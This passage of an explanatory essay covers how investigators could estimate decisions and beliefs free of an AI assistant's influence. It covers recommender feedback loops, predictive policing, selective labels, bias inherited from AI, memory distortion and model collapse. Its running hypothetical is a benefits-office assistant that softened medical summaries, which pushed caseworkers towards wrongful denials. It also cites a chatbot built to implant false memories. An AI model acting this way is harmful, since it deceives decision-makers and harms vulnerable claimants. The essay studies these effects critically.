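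4. A single probability, α, covers every round of feedback. Its effect weakens to α² in the second round, α³ in the third, and so on.
5. The rounds shrink fast enough for their total to be finite.

After adjusting the table for users' averages and items' sizes, they get

R_obs = R_true (I + αM + α²M² + α³M³ + …)

where M = R_trueᵀR_true measures how similar the ratings of each pair of items are, and I leaves the table unchanged. The first term is the true ratings. The second is the recommendations based on those ratings, the third is the recommendations based on those recommendations, and so on.

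A technique called singular value decomposition splits such a table into separate patterns, for example that people who like one space film tend to like the others. Each pattern has a strength, its singular value. In this model the loop strengthens every pattern without mixing them, so a pattern of true strength σ appears as

σ_obs = σ + ασ³ + α²σ⁵ + … = σ ÷ (1 − ασ²)

With α = 1, a true value of 0.5 becomes 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.667. A value of 0.1 hardly changes, while 0.9 becomes 4.74, so the loop exaggerates strong patterns most. Solving for the true value gives

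σ_true = −1/(2ασ_obs) + √(1/(4α²σ_obs²) + 1/α)

For an observed 0.667, the formula gives −0.75 + √1.5625 = −0.75 + 1.25 = 0.5, the correct value. The algorithm adjusts the table, splits it into patterns, keeps the strongest ones, applies the formula to each and rebuilds the table.

The answer depends on α, which the researchers don't estimate. The same observed value of 0.667 would come from a true value of 0.56 if α were 0.5, or 0.667 if nobody had followed any recommendations. The researchers set α to 1 for all their real datasets because that setting separates recommended ratings from the rest most clearly.

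### What the tests found

Without a recommender, the recovered ratings should increase linearly with the observed ones. Sinha and colleagues score a dataset by the share of ratings that deviate from that line. In simulations, where they knew the true influence, the score increased as the influence did. For the real datasets, they knew only what kind of feedback users had been exposed to.

| Dataset | Feedback | Score |
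|---|---|---|
| Jester (jokes), two versions | None | 0.04 and 0.05 |
| MusicLab, download counts hidden | None | 0.11 |
| MusicLab, download counts shown | Popularity | 0.15 |
| Netflix | Recommender | 0.27 |
| MovieLens, three versions of increasing size | Recommender | 0.28, 0.30 and 0.38 |

The scores are in the right order, but a single score is hard to interpret. MusicLab scored 0.11 with no feedback, almost as much as food reviews (0.12). A beer-review site scored 0.22, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that reviewers may have been responding to common features such as alcohol content, but that would be taste, not influence. They also take Netflix's lower score as a sign that its recommender matched people's tastes better than MovieLens did, but Netflix's users may have ignored its recommendations more often.

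The same ambiguity arises when people influence each other. Friends may behave alike because one copied the other, or because they were already alike when they became friends. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that separating these explanations takes strong assumptions. If two caseworkers write similar denials, investigators can't tell from the denials alone whether both absorbed the assistant's views or always thought alike.

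### When the influence is too strong

The last three assumptions limit the recommender's effects so that, as Sinha and colleagues put it, "they cannot dominate the world". Those limits might hold over a short period, or if people's own tastes still affect their choices more than the recommender does. They are much less safe to assume after months of influence.

The formula's output also doesn't show when the condition fails. Suppose α is 1 and a pattern has a true value of 1.2, so each round adds more than the last. After two rounds of feedback, the observed value is 1.2 + 1.73 + 2.49 = 5.42. The formula returns 0.91, which looks reasonable, but with α = 1 it returns a number below 1 whatever the observed value is.

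*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated such loops and found that the variety of what each person consumed kept falling as the loop ran, for every recommender and dataset tested. A correction that works for the first month may therefore be too small for the ninth. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) show more generally that when predictions affect what they predict, there is a fundamental trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

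The third assumption is the most obvious problem for the benefits office. It requires a user's average rating to stay roughly the same, which for an office would mean a roughly constant denial rate. The method might show which claims had moved relative to others, but it would rule out the rise from 22% to 30% by assumption. It also doesn't account for the memo, which changed the rule for thousands of claims at once.

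### Patrols that create their own records

Investigators can do better if they know how the records were produced. Some police forces have used software called PredPol to decide where to send patrols. It treats crimes like earthquakes, which make aftershocks nearby more likely. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats one critic's explanation that this works for earthquakes but not for policing because, with earthquakes, "you have seismographs everywhere". Police officers discover crimes only where they patrol.

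Ensign, Friedler and colleagues model this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) with one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, he or she adds another ball of the same colour. When both areas have the same crime rate, the officer's long-run split between them is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually visits only the second area. Its slightly higher rate brings more visits, which produce more records, and the neglected area produces no records that could correct the mistake.

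The remedy is to give each discovered crime less weight the more likely the police were to be there. Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10% per day, and over 1,000 days the officer spends 900 in area A and 100 in area B. The officer records 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Dividing each count by the share of days spent there gives 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100, so the corrected counts are equal. Auditors use the same weighting when they sample risky claims more heavily. Ensign and colleagues get a similar result by randomly discarding 90% of the records from A and 10% from B.

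They tested this in simulations based on Oakland, California. One area began with 609 past incidents and another with 7, although estimated drug use was only about 50% higher in the first. The first area should have received 61% of patrols, in proportion to drug use. Its share reached 100% without the correction but settled near 61% with it. Correcting the records also brought PredPol's own predictions close to the right ratio on average, though the predictions remained noisy.

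Crimes reported by residents don't depend on patrols, so including them reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For Oakland's two busiest areas, the researchers' formula gives the busier one about 60% of patrols when reported and discovered crimes count equally, instead of the 56.7% it should get. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulated Baltimore, also found that patrols were less evenly spread after about a year than on the first day.

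The benefits office could use the same correction if the assistant chose which claimants to check for undeclared earnings. Investigators would need to know each claimant's chance of being checked, which may be difficult even with complete logs. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows that an analysis goes wrong if it leaves out information the system used, and that common engineering practices cause such omissions. For example, if the assistant used scan quality and the investigators leave it out, their weights will be wrong.

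As with risk-based sampling, weighting can't help where the chance of selection was zero, for example if the assistant never selected anyone over 60. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) shows how to calculate a range in such cases, using limits on what the missing results could be.

Weighting also assumes that the records are accurate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reports are often skewed, and that their correction might then fail. Weighting adjusts for which claims the office looked at, but it can't correct a summary that has been softened.

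Even a successful correction can make some predictions worse. *BPL* (2025) reports that a recent method for removing bias from recommender data did better on a test of counterfactual ratings but much worse at predicting ratings from users' actual interactions. An office would have to decide whether to estimate what its caseworkers would have done without the AI's influence or to predict what they will do next week.

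### Correcting for a suggested answer

Researchers who collect image labels have a problem closer to the caseworkers'. To save time, they show people a picture with a suggested label, such as "cup", and people tend to accept the suggestion when they are unsure. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured this bias by collecting a small set of labels without suggestions, then applied a correction that removed up to about half of it. The correction comes from *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023), where it reduced the bias by 20% to 65% on four datasets, leaving 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points of bias.

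A simple version for the office might assume that caseworkers follow a recommendation to deny without further thought in some share δ of cases, and otherwise decide as they would have done alone. If they deny 60% of the claims for which the assistant recommends denial, then

60% = δ + (1 − δ) × unaided rate

The unaided rate is 50% if δ is 20%, and about 56% if δ is 10%. Both values of δ are consistent with the 60%, so the office needs a small holdout group of similar claims decided without a recommendation, ideally from before the assistant had changed anyone's views.

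As with blind re-decision, a single correction wouldn't fit every kind of claim. Penquitt and colleagues found a clear bias for kitchen objects but little or none in one set of street scenes.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

Some information is missing because of the decisions themselves, which is known as the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a company that made small loans. If a loan officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but if the officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment to record.

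Suppose the benefits office reviews each claim after paying it for a year, using medical checks and earnings reports that only people on benefit must supply. Of the 70,000 approved claims, 7,000 fail the review. Investigators want to know how many of all 100,000 claims would have failed if the office had approved everyone. The office never reviewed the 30,000 denied claims, so the answer could be anything from 7,000 (if none of them would have failed) to 37,000 (if all would have).

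The range of 7% to 37% is 30 points wide because 30% of the outcomes are missing. The economist Charles Manski derives the general rule in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003):

overall rate = (rate among seen × share seen) + (rate among missing × share missing)

The rate among the missing cases can be anything from 0% to 100%, so the width always equals the share missing. Investigators can narrow the range only by adding assumptions:

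| Assumption about the denied claims | Share of all claims that would fail |
|---|---|
| None | 7% to 37% |
| At least as likely to fail as approved claims | 10% to 37% |
| At least as likely, and at most three times as likely | 10% to 16% |
| Exactly as likely | 10% |

The last row is the convenient assumption that outcomes are missing at random. Manski points out that the data can never refute it, since the evidence against it would be the missing outcomes. The assumption in the second row looks safe for an ordinary office, which presumably denies weaker claims, but it's less safe here because softened summaries may have led caseworkers to deny some of the strongest. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops the approach in the third row, where investigators assume a limit on how far the unseen cases differ from the seen ones. They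 have to base that limit on knowledge of the subject.

Differences between caseworkers can also help. Suppose the office assigns claims by lottery and its most lenient caseworker approves 90%. If 13% of all this caseworker's claims are approved and later fail the review, approving the remaining 10% as well would bring the failures to between 13% and 23%. The lottery gives every caseworker a similar mix of claims, so roughly the same range applies to the whole office. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such differences to tighten the bounds.

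### What investigators can learn without the missing outcomes

Investigators can sometimes compare two ways of deciding without knowing how accurate either is. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove this for trials that randomly choose which cases humans decide with an AI's advice. Suppose such a trial at the benefits office gives these figures, as shares of all claims:

| | Denied | Approved but later failed review |
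|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 25% | 8% |
| With the assistant | 30% | 7% |

Let q be the unknown percentage of all claims that would fail a review. Without the assistant, wrong approvals are 8% of claims, so right denials are q − 8. Denials total 25%, so wrong denials are 25 − (q − 8), or 33 − q. Adding the wrong approvals gives a total error of 41 − q. The same steps with the assistant give 44 − q. Random assignment makes q the same in both groups, apart from chance, so the assistant adds three percentage points of error whatever q is.

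This counts both kinds of error equally, though the office could give wrong denials more weight. It also assumes that how the office reaches a decision doesn't affect the outcome. The office could again estimate only a range for how well a corrected assistant would do alone, because it would have no outcomes for claims that the new assistant would approve but both groups of caseworkers had denied.

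In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) extend this work to the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness to two groups. They get a single answer only if outcomes are missing at random among people with the same recorded characteristics, and every kind of person has some chance of having their outcome observed. Without those assumptions, they get a range of possible trade-offs, which can still be enough to reject an algorithm. For some measures, if the current algorithm can't be among the best whatever the missing outcomes are, their method constructs one that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair.

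### When the decisions themselves may be altered

The no-AI baseline needs a different range because the office has a decision for every claim, but the AI's influence may have altered some of them. *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995) shows that an upper limit on the share of errors is often enough to calculate bounds.

If the assistant changed at most 10% of decisions, the office would have denied between 20% and 40% of claims without it. The lower figure applies if every change was from approval to denial, and the upper figure if every change was from denial to approval. If the changes were unrelated to how the office would otherwise have decided, the range would narrow to between 22% and 33%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains the difference between these two cases. That assumption would be hard to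 defend here, because a softened letter matters most when the claim was strong.

Investigators can also ask how much influence there could have been before a conclusion no longer holds. They can conclude that the office would have denied at least 20% of claims without the assistant, as long as the assistant changed no more than 10% of decisions. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) traces this idea, called the breakdown point, to the same 1995 paper.

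*Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) assumes that experts or earlier checks provide the limit. In the first month, the office might get one by comparing a sample of summaries with the original letters. By the ninth month, the memo and the caseworkers' changed expectations could have affected any decision, including those with accurate summaries. If investigators can't rule out that the assistant changed 70% or more of the decisions, the range runs from 0% to 100%.

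*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very conservative. Manski replies that precise answers based on indefensible assumptions are worse than wide ranges, and calls such answers "incredible certitude". An office deciding how much compensation to set aside can make little use of a range of 7% to 37%, but reporting 10% without the assumption behind it would mislead whoever sets the budget.

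Better data would reduce the need to choose, as Manski also argues in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025). *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which deliberately changing a platform's recommendations produced new data that let the system correct errors in its model of users.

The office could do something similar by approving 500 of the denied claims at random and reviewing them a year later. If a quarter failed, the estimate for all claims would be 14.5%, with a margin of error of about one point instead of a 30-point range. But those reviews would come at least a year after the original denials. By then, some of the 500 people would have recovered, and others would have become sicker while they had no support.

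## Can people recover what they would have believed?

Most of the people who made the decisions still work at the benefits office, so investigators could ask them. The manager might describe what they thought of back complaints before reading the assistant's briefing. The caseworker might say how they would have decided the former warehouse worker's claim from the doctor's letter alone. Experiments suggest that people are bad at working out what they thought, or would have thought, without an influence, and that they don't realise it.

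### Biases that outlast the AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked volunteers to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture mixed dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. Some volunteers also saw recommendations from a supposed AI, which classified 50 of the 60 samples correctly but got all ten samples of one type wrong. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the recommendations misjudged an average of 2.21 of these ten samples, compared with 0.69 for those who worked alone.

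In the second experiment, 199 people continued the task after the researchers removed the AI. People who had the AI got 35% of the critical samples wrong while it was on and 18% wrong afterwards, compared with 5% for people who had never had it. Among people who had used the AI, the bias also spread to a kind of sample on which it had never advised them. The researchers added five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. People who had used the AI put an average of 2.91 of the five in the category its mistakes had favoured, while the others put 2.15 there.

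Doing the task alone first did not help people resist the bad advice later, contrary to what Vicente and Matute expected. In a third experiment, with 197 people, those who started alone misjudged 7% of the critical samples, then 37% once the AI began advising them. Those who started with the AI misjudged 37%, then 33% after it was turned off. Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to protect the participants, since about 81% of them did notice.

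The later judgement of people who started alone was no better protected than anyone else's, but their early answers were on record and the AI couldn't have affected them. To learn how these people judged without the AI, investigators would have done better to look up those answers than to ask again.

It is less clear why the bias persisted. People may have needed time to get back into the habit of looking carefully, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. Vicente and Matute think people probably learned a rule, because in the third experiment the errors hardly fell after the AI was gone. If so, caseworkers won't recover just by going back to reading full files, because they will read them with the assistant's idea of a weak claim in mind.

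In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) compared the influence of AI with that of other people. They showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified the sets as more sad 65% of the time.

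New participants then judged each set of faces before seeing the network's answer to it, so they weren't copying it. Before they worked with the network, 49.9% of their answers were "more sad". This rose to 56.3% while they worked with it, reaching 61% in the last block of the experiment. When participants saw other people's answers instead of the network's, their own answers didn't change significantly.

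The network influenced participants more than other people did, partly because it was more biased and partly because participants trusted it more. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network, but only 11% with another person. When the researchers presented the network as a person, it influenced participants less.

### People underestimate the influence

Glickman and Sharot also asked participants how much they thought algorithms had influenced them. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, with help from three algorithms. One was accurate, one gave estimates about 25 points too high, and one was right on average but erratic. Relative to people's own starting points, the biased algorithm increased their bias as much as the accurate one improved their accuracy. Yet they reported that the accurate one had influenced them more. Caseworkers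 might similarly credit the assistant for what it taught them correctly and overlook the errors it taught them.

Opinions can shift unnoticed too. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Some were given an autocomplete tool that the researchers had set to favour one side. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the first experiment, people given the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions.

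Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their attitudes shifted less. Writing alongside the suggestions therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of reading the arguments. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

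In the second experiment, the researchers measured each person's attitude weeks beforehand, so they could see whether it changed. People who wrote without AI did not shift. About three-quarters of those with AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied it had affected their thinking. Even if the manager sincerely says the briefing only confirmed what they already thought, investigators can't take that as evidence that it did.

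### Do warnings help?

The office could tell its staff that the assistant was biased and ask them to allow for it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the tool's bias before the essay and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had more success with the tissue samples. In the last of three experiments, with 243 people, the warning said that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. These are the shares of critical samples that each group got wrong:

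| | First phase (AI on for the first two groups) | Second phase (AI off for everyone) |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| Had the AI, without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning made little difference while the AI was on. Afterwards, people who had received no warning made significantly more errors (24%) than people who had never had the AI (6%), while those who had been warned (15%) did not. This comparison overstates the warning's protection, because the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant either, and the warned group's error rate was still more than twice that of people who had never had the AI. On the evenly mixed samples, people who had used the AI leaned towards its bias more than those who had never had it.

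The wording of a warning may matter. In the first experiment, people who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misjudged 13% of the critical samples while using it. The figure was 20% for people who read that 80% were correct and 29% for people who read neither. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was significant, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

The two teams' results are therefore closer than they first appear, and the remaining difference has several possible explanations. Someone who distrusts a label on a tissue sample can look at the cells again, but there is no similar way to check an opinion on the death penalty. Vicente and Matute also counted errors after the AI was turned off, while Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured attitudes just after people had written an essay with an AI's help.

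The kind of warning could be another reason. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and it tried to correct them. Among those given no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those first told that the model was biased against their political party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, and they argued back more. A specific reason to distrust the source may work better than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes, but most of the persuasive effect remained.

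The caseworkers' task partly resembles both kinds of experiment. They can check whether a letter mentions a ten-minute limit, but whether ten minutes counts as "severe" is closer to an opinion, and a warning might do less to restore their original view of that.

### Loss of skill

A caseworker who has adopted the assistant's views makes mistakes in a particular direction, while one who is out of practice at reading long files makes more mistakes of every kind and may need training rather than a correction to their beliefs.

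The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors use it partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021 (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without the software, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

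This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed, and that it isn't clear whether the centres randomly selected all the later patients examined without AI. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. However, the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have increased detection because men are more likely to have adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends to the possible explanations. Its search found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill through AI.

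Two other studies found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rates before and after AI were practically the same. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) studied a centre in Japan that had the software in half its examination rooms. Detection without it did not decline over three years.

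Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the Polish one because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, any loss of skill may fade once people stop using AI. But the less experienced Norwegians were also gaining experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them did few examinations in the last period.

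A randomised experiment found that people did worse on their own after only a few minutes of AI help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. These people solved 57% of the last three, against 74% for people who had worked alone. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants could pass that test by asking the AI. They fixed this in a second experiment with 585 people, and the gap narrowed to 71% against 77%. It was widest for people who said they had mainly asked for answers, who solved 65%. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, but people chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain this.

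In the office, the direction of a caseworker's errors can help distinguish lost skill from views adopted from the assistant. Suppose a caseworker takes 40 old files on which outside reviewers agree, decides them again, and gets ten wrong. Five wrongful denials and five wrongful approvals would suggest lost skill in reading files. Nine wrongful denials, mostly of claims for back complaints, would suggest that the caseworker had adopted the assistant's view of such claims, unless their decisions from before the assistant were just as strict. Repeating the test a few weeks after the office switches the assistant off may show whether some of the skill returns.

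### Memory adjusts to the new view

Even a manager who accepts that the assistant changed their mind may not remember what they used to think. In *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), George Goethals and Richard Reckman describe an experiment on busing, the practice of taking children to schools outside their neighbourhood to reduce racial segregation. They first recorded high-school students' opinions on busing. A week or two later, groups of students who agreed with each other discussed it with another student, whom the researchers had secretly given strong arguments for the opposite side. Many of the students changed their minds.

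The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers, reminding them that their recall would be checked against the answers on file. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered well, but the others remembered opinions close to their new ones. Those who had originally supported busing recalled, on average, having opposed it. They misremembered even though they knew they would be checked, so asking the manager to be honest won't solve this problem.

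Learning how things turned out also distorts memory, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes. Afterwards, people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1975). At the office, this could push testimony the other way. Once caseworkers hear that the assistant softened medical letters, some may sincerely remember having doubts all along. They also have a motive to blame the assistant for denials they signed.

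The interview itself can create false memories, especially if a chatbot conducts it. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), researchers showed 200 people a video of a robbery and then questioned them in different ways. Some of the questions contained false details, such as a car when the robbers had arrived on foot. A chatbot that affirmed and elaborated on people's wrong answers produced about 1.7 times as many false memories as a written questionnaire with the same questions, and more than three times as many as no questioning. The number had not fallen a week later. The researchers had designed the chatbot to mislead, so the study doesn't show how often an ordinary chatbot would. But an investigator who asks "When did you first notice that the summaries were too mild?" could mislead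 people in the same way, because the question assumes that they noticed.

### How long does persuasion last?

If the assistant's influence wore off quickly, investigators could wait and then ask people what they believe. The evidence is mixed, and most of it concerns single conversations. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed, and a chatbot argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on political opinions remained after a month.

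Neither result applies easily to nine months of summaries. Repetition might make the effect last longer, and the caseworkers also acted on what they read, thousands of times. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions, apparently because they had guessed which criteria the model used. Waiting also has a drawback, since staff talk to each other, read about the investigation and forget.

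### How to interview the staff

The experiments suggest an order for the work, though none of them tested the procedure as a whole:

1. *Secure dated documents first.* Investigators copy the emails, forecasts, case notes and training material that staff wrote before their earliest contact with AI, and check that the dates are sound. In one such email, the manager might have told a colleague that about half of all back complaints looked strong.
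2. *Say as little as possible about the suspicion.* Interviewers see people separately and tell them that they are reviewing how the office makes decisions. They don't mention softened letters, and they don't let a chatbot ask the questions.
3. *Take unaided judgements before showing any AI material.* Each person decides a set of complete files from before the memo, without summaries. They also answer questions such as "Out of 100 people with back complaints, how many have evidence of severe limitation?"
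4. *Give the same files and questions to comparable people who never used the assistant.* They could be outside deciders like those in a blind re-decision, provided that their own office didn't copy the memo.
5. *Ask what people remember, in open questions.* Interviewers write down the answers and how sure each person is, then compare them with the documents.
6. *Show the AI material last.* Whatever people say after seeing it goes in a separate part of the record, because it may owe more to hindsight than to memory.

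The third step measures what staff think now, which may still include the assistant's influence, and the fourth helps estimate how much of that influence remains. Suppose the office's caseworkers deny 45% of the test files and the outsiders deny 30%. If the office's denial rate for such claims used to be three percentage points higher than that of the outsiders' office, about 12 points of the 15-point gap could be left over from the assistant. With only ten people in each group, the margin of error would be wide. Other changes at the office could also have contributed to the gap.

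When a document and a memory disagree about what someone used to think, the document should normally take precedence. But documents can mislead too. An email to a superior may give the view the superior wanted to hear, and a chatbot may have helped write one sent after the assistant arrived. Without a document, a recollection is weak evidence of an earlier belief, but it can still help locate better evidence. For example, a caseworker who remembers a colleague objecting to the memo in a meeting may be wrong about what the colleague said but right that the meeting took place, and somebody may have kept the minutes.

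Investigators can also test a person's memory on questions where they have a record of the person's earlier answers. Suppose the manager once forecast approval rates for eight types of claim. When the manager tries to recall those forecasts, the figures are off by three points for the types that the assistant's briefings never mentioned, but 12 points too low for the others. The manager's memory of a ninth type, which the briefings covered but the forecasts did not, then deserves little weight. Adding 12 points might not correct the error, since it may differ from one type to another.

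An office that still uses an assistant can collect better evidence for later by having caseworkers record a provisional decision before opening each summary. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI. But the participants who judged faces also gave their own answers first every time, and those answers still drifted towards the network's. A caseworker's provisional decisions from the first morning would show how they judged claims without the assistant, but by the ninth month their decisions would follow thousands of its summaries.

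## Can a model trained on contaminated data be restored?

The assistant can drift along with the caseworkers only if its output goes back into a model. This can happen in two ways. The assistant may search the archive and read its own summaries, as it did when it wrote the briefing on back complaints, which leaves its weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. Or the contractor may tune the assistant every month on the office's latest summaries and decisions, which changes the weights. If neither has happened, the model doesn't need restoring, and investigators can concentrate on the records and the staff.

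Suppose the contractor did tune the assistant on its own output. The danger then is model collapse, the gradual loss of variety and accuracy.

### How a model loses variety

The simplest example is a model that is a single bell curve. Suppose the severity of back complaints follows a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. Someone draws 100 invented cases from the curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood. They then draw the next 100 cases from the new curve, and so on.

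The maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is the cases' average squared distance from their own mean. This estimate is slightly too low on average, because the cases' average squared distance from the true mean is always larger. For n cases, the estimate is expected to fall short by one nth of the variance, so each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n. With n = 100, about 61% of the variance is left after 50 rounds (0.99⁵⁰) and 13% after 200.

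The extreme cases disappear much faster than the variance shrinks. If the variance falls to 61% of its original value and the mean stays at 5, the share of cases with a severity above 9 falls by more than three-quarters, from 2.3% to 0.5%.

Statisticians can correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that even with this correction, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 if the sample size is fixed. To see how both can be true, suppose each round is equally likely to raise the variance by half or cut it by half. The average over many runs stays the same because a few runs end up with enormous variances. But a rise and a fall together leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the variance, so a run with 50 of each ends with less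 than a millionth of what it started with. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single run matters, rather than the average, because nobody can afford to train a large language model many times and average the results.

Large samples slow model collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that the number of training rounds before the variance vanishes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, n.

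### Why the original can't be read back

Words and categories disappear in a similar way. If one file in 1,000 is about a particular illness, a random sample of 1,000 files has a 37% chance of containing none of them (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A model that copies the frequencies in a sample with none gives the illness a probability of zero. It will never generate a file about the illness, so no later model trained only on its output can learn about it.

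Suresh and colleagues also worked out how long this takes. By their formula, a word that occurs once in the original data has about a 17% chance of surviving nine rounds. The chance is about 85% for a word that occurs ten times, and a word that occurs 100 times is almost certain to survive.

Collapsed data don't show what was lost. Suppose one archive has six files on back pain, three on depression and one on lupus, and another is the same except that its last file is on epilepsy. After a round or two, both could consist of seven files on back pain and three on depression. Nobody could tell from those ten files which archive they came from, or whether it had ever included a third illness.

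Even a completely collapsed dataset reveals little about the original data. Shumailov and colleagues showed that when only one category is left, each category's chance of being the survivor equals its original share. An archive that now contains only back pain could easily have started with 60% back pain or with 40%. To recover the original, investigators need information from outside the collapsed data.

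### What the first experiments found

In work first circulated in 2023, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each new model on text generated by the previous one. Later models were worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. They produced more of the text that had been likely under the first model, but also some that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each round of training, performance fell only slightly.

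*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez et al., 2024) studied image generators. Models trained only on generated faces produced images with a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger with each generation of models. Adding the same real photographs to the training data every time only delayed the decline, but adding enough new ones each time prevented it.

They also tested the common practice of favouring typical, good-looking outputs over unusual ones, which preserved quality but made variety disappear faster. In their bell-curve version, each model's samples have only a fraction λ of its variance. If λ is 0.9, nine rounds leave about 39% of the variance, however large the sample is. Favouring typical outputs is probably a greater danger to the benefits office than sampling error. With 10,000 summaries a month, nine rounds of sampling error would remove less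 than 0.1% of the variance in the bell-curve model. But if the contractor tuned the assistant only on summaries approved by supervisors, and supervisors tended to approve those that sounded normal, the unusual descriptions could be gone within the year.

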